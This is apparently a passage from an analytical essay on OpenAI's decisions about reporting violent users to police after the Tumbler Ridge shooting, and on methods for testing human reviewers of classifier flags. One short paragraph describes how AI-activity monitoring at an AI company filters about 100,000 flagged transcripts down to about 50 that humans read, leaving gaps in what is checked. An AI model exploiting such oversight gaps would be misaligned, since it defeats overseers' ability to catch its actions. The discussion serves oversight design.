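Mint reports that in another case OpenAI had told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. The company decided against reporting a teenager in Texas who had role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun. The Texas teenager hasn't committed any violence that employees know of.

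From what is public, the Texas user's messages sound at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's. This suggests that OpenAI couldn't have told from the messages alone which of the two would kill people. It doesn't show that leaving the Texas user alone was right, since he may have been dangerous and changed his mind.

### Judging a threshold after a disaster

People who know how something ended tend to think they would have seen it coming. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged before any flood thought it should, while more than half of those told that a flood had later happened thought the city was negligent for not paying. Jurors in the Tumbler Ridge cases would face the same difficulty, knowing of a far worse outcome.

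Even someone free of this bias couldn't judge OpenAI's threshold from the shooting alone. Suppose that in June 2025 the company had N accounts that looked as worrying as Van Rootselaar's, and that one of those users went on to attack people. If missing an attack is R times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold rule says that referring all of them was right only if

N < R + 1

On the example platform, R is 4, so referring such accounts would have been justified only if there were fewer than five of them. Someone who counts eight deaths as 1,000 times as bad as a needless police visit would accept referring up to 1,000 accounts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows N. The 15 to 30 referrals a year don't help estimate it, because they count accounts that met the threshold, and N includes those that fell just short.

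R also depends on what the police could have done. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," British Columbia alleges in its complaint, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The RCMP, Canada's national police force, could have prevented the attack, perhaps by removing guns from the house. But officers might have found a teenager who said she was writing fiction, and left. If a call had only a one in ten chance of preventing the attack, R would fall from 1,000 to 100.

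OpenAI's lawyers also point out that her use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, according to Infobae. That drop came after the June decision, so it can't help justify the decision.

The best evidence against the old threshold comes from before the shooting. Investigators reportedly thought at the time that the company referred too few people. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine its criteria "several months" before her letter, so it had begun to reconsider them before anyone died. This evidence doesn't establish N, but it doesn't rely on hindsight either.

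If OpenAI adopted looser criteria before February 2026, it could have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check. Rereading a few hundred old files would have been very little work compared with the harm of missing one attacker.

### What OpenAI changed

The post of 28 April describes a staged review. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff examine the messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk with structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk.

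This is a reasonable outline, and the later stages add expertise that the first reviewers may lack. But OpenAI gives no time limits and doesn't explain what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the final decision. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had a similar complaint about the February letter. He said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for putting its promises into practice, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

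On 30 October, OpenAI reported in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times the earlier figure. Some of the rise may come from more users or from counting more kinds of case, but OpenAI has clearly become much more willing to refer cases to the police.

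The post also described a way to act without the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). A wrongly ended chat is a nuisance, so a fairly low threshold makes sense. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for violence, provided the family has linked its accounts. These alerts bring in people who know the user.

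OpenAI's false-referral rate isn't known, either before or after the change. The company says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that it doesn't reveal how many led to arrests or charges. With 200 referrals, OpenAI would have reported 160 harmless people in three months if one in five referrals concerned a real threat, and 40 if four in five did. The looser criteria have probably raised the share of false referrals.

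One of the two news reports OpenAI linked to support its claim shows how hard it is to count successes. It concerned a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now keeps him away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

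If the lawyer is right, the Brazilian authorities had to judge the user's messages without the chatbot's replies, which OpenAI could easily have supplied. A violent sentence means something different if the chatbot had just proposed a story. The referral may still have saved a child's life, but the arrest doesn't show whether it did, because the police based it on the same messages.

Another referral to the FBI in 2026 ended in a conviction. That is stronger support than an arrest, since a court has examined the evidence. But a conviction for one offence doesn't show that a worse attack would have followed, or how many other referrals led officers to someone harmless.

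The first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, with an update every six months. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but, as Rijo points out, no particular measures. It already counts other kinds of reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. For violence, the useful figures would be how many accounts reached the last stage of review, how many of those OpenAI referred, and what the police found. The number of accounts that reached the last stage would also help outsiders estimate N.

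### Where the lawsuits stand

Families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits by the end of summer. In September, after mediation failed, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district sued later that month, and by November 41 cases were before Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California.

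Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but he and OpenAI deny that they had a legal duty to do so. In November they asked Corley to dismiss all 41 cases. They argue that the US constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, the husband of a victim, relied on the duty of Californian psychotherapists to protect anyone a patient threatens. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

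That is obviously true, but it doesn't settle whether a company that reads flagged conversations and decides which ones to report should have a similar duty. If courts impose one, they will need to set its terms carefully, because a company that is liable for every attacker it fails to report, but never for reporting someone harmless, would have an incentive to report nearly everyone.

OpenAI has also asked to move the case to British Columbia, and Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December. The province wants the case to stay in California because the chat logs and the company's internal review records are in the United States, according to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026).

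On 3 December, Corley refused to keep most of the chat material secret. She allowed narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The parties must file largely unredacted versions of the complaints by 8 December and then negotiate what to remove from the full logs, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

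The logs should show whether she named a target, and perhaps whether she gave a time. Readers will know what she did next, so they will struggle to see the messages as the reviewers saw them in June 2025. The internal review records would be more useful for judging the process, because they could show what the reviewers recommended and why the leaders disagreed.

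## Checking whether the review catches errors

A platform that hires good reviewers, hides the classifier's score from them and writes an escalation path may still not know whether they catch the classifier's mistakes. The figure it is most likely to have is the override rate, here the share of flags that reviewers reject, because the review software already records it.

Of the 5,090 flags in the platform's queue, 5,000 are false, so a perfect reviewer would reject 98.2 percent. Someone who rejected every flag unread would be closer to that rate, at 100 percent, than the platform's reviewer, who finds 81 of the 90 true cases and rejects 93.5 percent of all flags. Accuracy is no better as a measure, because rejecting everything scores 98.2 percent and the reviewer scores 94.9 percent.

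Let s be the share of true flags that the reviewer confirms and f the share of false ones. Then

flags confirmed = 90 × s + 5,000 × f

The platform sees only the total, 331. That total is consistent with s at 90 percent and f at 5 percent, but also with s at zero and f at 6.6 percent, or s at 100 percent and f at 4.8 percent. The override rate would be the same whether the reviewer missed every attacker or none. The total narrows f to between 4.8 and 6.6 percent, but only because someone has already worked out that about 90 flags are true. If 300 were true, f could be anywhere from 0.6 to 6.9 percent.

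Reviewers' reasons for overriding flags are more useful than the override rate. *Human review*, an audit guide from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reviewer's reason for it. If reviewers give "song lyrics" as the reason for a third of the flags they reject, an engineer can work on how the classifier handles lyrics.

### Planting cases with known answers

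Airports have a similar problem, since almost no passenger carries a bomb and a screener who passed every bag would nearly always be right. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). If the screener raises the alarm, the system reveals that the threat image was added and shows the bag again without it. If the screener misses it, the system displays a message saying so.

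*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, is the largest study of whether screeners' scores on planted images reflect how well they catch real prohibited items. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher on planted images was associated with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But the planted images were easier to catch than the real items, of which screeners caught only 79 percent.

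Buser and colleagues needed many images to tell individual screeners apart. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. Experts recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, which took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last. The number rose because scores had improved over the four years and the screeners differed less. The screeners may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the images.

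Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had found the same difficulty in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, which compared screeners' scores on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.33 for 333 people checking cabin baggage, even with seven months of results. It was 0.70 with one month of results for 74 people checking hold baggage, where the images were harder and showed whole prepared bags.

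Planted cases can also look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one planted image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. They estimate that fixing the badly aligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. Written messages may be harder to fake than X-ray images of bombs, but nobody seems to have tested this.

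Planted images can also show when people tire. CASRA (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, describes airport data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

Hofer and Schwaninger point out that a screener who raises the alarm on every bag will catch every planted bomb. In their cabin baggage study, screeners' alarm rates on bags without a planted item ranged from 0 to 19 percent. This flaw matters even more when testing the review of flags. The test has to include harmless cases, and plenty of them in a queue where wrongful confirmations cause much of the harm.

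The platform could run the test like this:

1. Collect closed cases in which someone has established the truth independently, and change the names and details. Include true and harmless cases, with hard examples of both.
2. Put them into the queue at random times, with the usual layout and a believable account history. Tell reviewers that the queue contains such cases, but not which ones they are.
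3. Save the reviewer's verdict, then withdraw the case before it reaches the next level, so that nobody calls the police about an invented account.
4. Count wrongly confirmed false flags and wrongly rejected true flags separately.
5. Tell the reviewer the answer.

The last step may be the only feedback a reviewer gets. Seeded false flags that score 0.95 or above also trigger the second screen, so they show how many reviewers change a correct answer after seeing the score.

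One reviewer would need ten hours to review 60 false and 60 true planted cases. Adding them would raise the share of true flags in the queue from 1.8 to 2.9 percent. Fake targets increased false alarms in simulated breast screening, so planting far more cases could change how reviewers judge the real flags.

### What 60 cases can show

Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 6 of the 60 seeded false flags, or 10 percent. A different 60 would probably have produced a slightly different count. The Wilson interval gives the range of true error rates that fit such a result:

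[p + k²/2n ± k × √(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] / (1 + k²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and k is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is about 5 to 20 percent. A colleague who confirms 3 of 60 gets an interval of about 2 to 14 percent. The two intervals overlap so much that a manager has no good grounds for calling the colleague better or for basing pay on the difference.

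If a reviewer confirms 55 of 60 flags known to be wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for their rate of confirming wrong flags starts at 82 percent. Even a test this small is enough to show that the reviewer is rubber-stamping flags.

Pooling the reviewers' results gives a more precise estimate of the team's error rate. If ten reviewers each see 60 seeded false flags and wrongly confirm 5 percent overall, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 3.5 to 7 percent. Once the error rate passes about 6.5 percent, a typical confirmed flag falls below the platform's threshold for a police referral. That rate is within the interval, so even 600 cases don't quite show whether the team is accurate enough.

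Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining both kinds of error in an index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of true flags confirmed) − z(share of false flags confirmed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50 percent at zero. The platform's reviewer confirms 90 percent of true flags and 5 percent of false ones, so d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. A second reviewer who confirms 80 percent of true flags and 1.9 percent of false ones has the same d′. That person is just as good at telling threats from jokes but wants more evidence before confirming, so the manager should talk to them about where to draw the line instead of sending them for training. If the first reviewer began to rely on the classifier and confirmed 30 percent of false flags, while still confirming 90 percent of true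 ones, d′ would drop to 1.8.

Gan and Gan also warn that seeded cases measure only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### Reading a sample again

Checking a random sample of real, closed flags can reveal errors nobody thought of. Someone removes the verdicts and mixes the sample with new flags. An experienced reviewer then reads them with more time and, if possible, facts the first reviewer lacked. A third person settles any differences. The ICO's guide tells organisations to write down the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will accept. It also calls for a way to overturn decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer".

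The platform should check confirmed and rejected flags separately. It can reread all 331 confirmed flags in 28 hours. The 4,759 rejected flags are much harder to check, because only nine are true flags that were wrongly rejected. A random sample of 300 would take 25 hours to reread and has a 56 percent chance of containing none of the nine.

Finding no errors in a sample of rejected flags would be weak evidence that the reviewer misses few attackers. By the *rule of three*, if n cases contain no errors, the real error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 300 cases that is 1 percent, or 48 missed attackers among all the rejected flags, which is more than half of the 90 attackers. Seeded true flags work much better, since a reviewer who misses one in ten would probably miss about six of 60. The platform could also reread the roughly 430 rejected flags that scored 0.95 or above, which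 contain four of the nine missed attackers.

### Looking where the classifier found nothing

A reviewer could pass every test so far while the classifier misses ten true cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, notes that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

Testing reviewers only checks how they handle the cases that reach them, and at AI companies that can be a tiny share. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. Software filters and summarises these flags, and people read about 50. Testing those readers wouldn't show whether the filter had discarded the most serious of the rest, or what the monitors had failed to flag.

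Staff can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged ones, which works when true cases are common. If 5 percent of benefit claims were fraudulent and the classifier missed them all, 600 random claims would contain about 30 fraudulent ones. This method is very unlikely to work on the platform, where only ten of the 994,910 unflagged accounts are missed cases. Staff could spend 833 hours reading 10,000 of those accounts and still have a 90 percent chance of finding none of the ten. Using the rule of three, they could then conclude only that they were probably missing fewer than 300.

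Reviewers looking for missed cases would find more of them just below the threshold. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold added 3,005 flags, five of them true. A random sample of 600 of those accounts would take 50 hours to read and contain one true case on average. User complaints and police inquiries can also reveal missed cases. The platform can also write threats from its own test accounts to see whether the classifier flags them, the reviewer confirms them, and the file reaches the decision authority in time, though a failure won't always show which step went wrong.

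### Appeals and Michigan's fraud cases

Following up outcomes means recording what happened after each verdict, such as what the police found or whether the user appealed and won. This can reveal facts about the person that another reader of the same file would never find, but most of those facts concern people the organisation acted against. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag on a real attacker, the mistake comes to light only after an attack or some other event. If nothing happens after a referral, the referral may have prevented an attack, or there may have been no attack to prevent.

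Appeals are even more selective, because people have to know that they can appeal. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's MIDAS system accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed 62,784 penalties that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017).

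| How the agency had reached its decision | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases, as The Guardian reported.

The gap doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases that went to them may have been stronger to begin with. The table also covers only people who received a penalty, so it omits every accusation that an investigator dismissed. The investigators could have caught most of the false flags they saw, or hardly any. To find out, the agency would have needed to count the dismissals and check whether they were right. The figures do show that investigators let through about 9,900 penalties that failed the agency's own later review.

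In May 2017, after reviewing about half of the cases that had involved staff, the agency listed its reasons for reversing fraud determinations in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. In 72 percent of the reversals, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they hadn't. A second look often didn't help because an investigator or colleague who applied the same rule would confirm the flag, however carefully they read the file. In another 15 percent of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new.

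A reversal didn't always mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The agency says most of these claimants had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. It also reversed the averaged-wage cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some reversals reflect missing evidence.

Appeals had settled only 4,955 of the Michigan cases, about 7 percent of the total. That low number was a poor measure of accuracy because people had only ten days to answer questionnaires sent to mailboxes they rarely checked, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The results of the appeals were a much better warning of errors, since Michigan's auditor found in 2016 that only 8 percent upheld the fraud finding (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The people affected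 waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

An organisation that gets few appeals should re-examine a random sample of the cases that people didn't appeal. A few hundred cases would have been enough to expose an error rate like Michigan's.

### When people make the result worse

A reviewer who catches some errors may also overturn correct answers, and the losses can outweigh the gains. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

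| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with an AI that scored 73 percent by itself. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

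The losses came in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as flag reviewers do. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. But the results varied greatly between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict the result in any one workplace.

The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found a similar loss (−0.35) in newer experiments with generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. But almost all the studies were different from the earlier ones, which makes the general pattern more believable. Results were better when people and AI did separate parts of a task.

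The platform already divides the work in that way. People alone would need over 83,000 hours to read a million accounts, so the classifier searches and the reviewer judges what it finds. The reviewer is also far better than the classifier at judging flagged accounts, since 98 percent of the classifier's flags are false. Combinations of people and AI did well under those conditions. There is more reason to worry about combining them in a hospital whose AI outperforms its doctors.

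### Redesigning the review or dropping it

The platform has already assigned a harm of 200 to missing an attacker, 50 to a wrongful police referral, and 1 to having a stranger read a harmless person's messages. It can use these values to test whether its review is worth having. The totals below cover the 5,090 flagged accounts and assume that the decision authority refers everyone the reviewers confirm.

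| Policy | Attackers missed | Harmless people referred | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off | 90 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Refer every flag unread | 0 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| One reviewer | 9 | 250 | 19,300 |
| One reviewer who confirms 30% of false flags | 9 | 1,500 | 81,800 |
| A second reader for confirmed flags, and a third if they disagree | 10 | 24 | about 8,700 |
| The same, but readers share 150 mistakes | 10 | 154 | about 15,000 |

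With a single reviewer, the platform does slightly more harm than it would with no system. The earlier rule that a flag deserves review above 0.5 percent depended on the review being correct. Using more reviewers per flag makes the system clearly worthwhile, unless they share so many mistakes that most of the benefit disappears. The platform has to measure its reviewers' errors to know which row applies to it.

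If the results are poor, the platform should first try to fix the cause, for example by giving reviewers more time, supplying a missing fact or showing them the score later, and then run another round of seeded cases. Dropping the human check makes sense where the machine alone does measurably better and a mistake is easy to undo, as when a platform hides a post for an hour. If no affordable review brings the total below 18,000, the platform should switch the system off.

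An organisation may still want to keep a review that adds no accuracy. The law may require a person's involvement, and someone accused of planning violence may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision. Gan and Gan add that skilled staff can take over if the machine fails. In their numerical model, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but lets its staff's skills decline and catches only 21.5 percent when the checker first breaks down. With a weaker checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 percent. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real workplace, but some regulators act on the same concern. American reactor operators, for example, must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status.

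These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify approving flags without real review. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that British law doesn't count such approval as meaningful involvement, and a reviewer who confirms 55 of 60 false flags can't honestly explain why. An organisation can also test whether review serves these other purposes, by asking reviewers to explain a few randomly chosen decisions or to judge seeded cases without the classifier's help.

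### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Possible causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject almost every flag | The flags are false, or nobody is reading them | Seeded true flags |
| Reviewers confirm more flags than they used to | More flags are true, or reviewers are deferring to the classifier | Seeded false flags |
| Reviewers nearly always agree | The cases are easy, or everyone lacks the same fact | Blind re-review by someone with more facts |
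| Hardly anyone appeals | Few decisions are wrong, or people don't know they can appeal | Re-review of a random sample who didn't appeal |
| No missed cases come to light | The classifier misses few, or nobody looks | A sample from just below the threshold, plus test accounts |
| Seeded results are good but many referrals prove false | The seeded cases are too easy, or the real ones turn on facts outside the file | Follow-up of referrals, then harder seeded cases |
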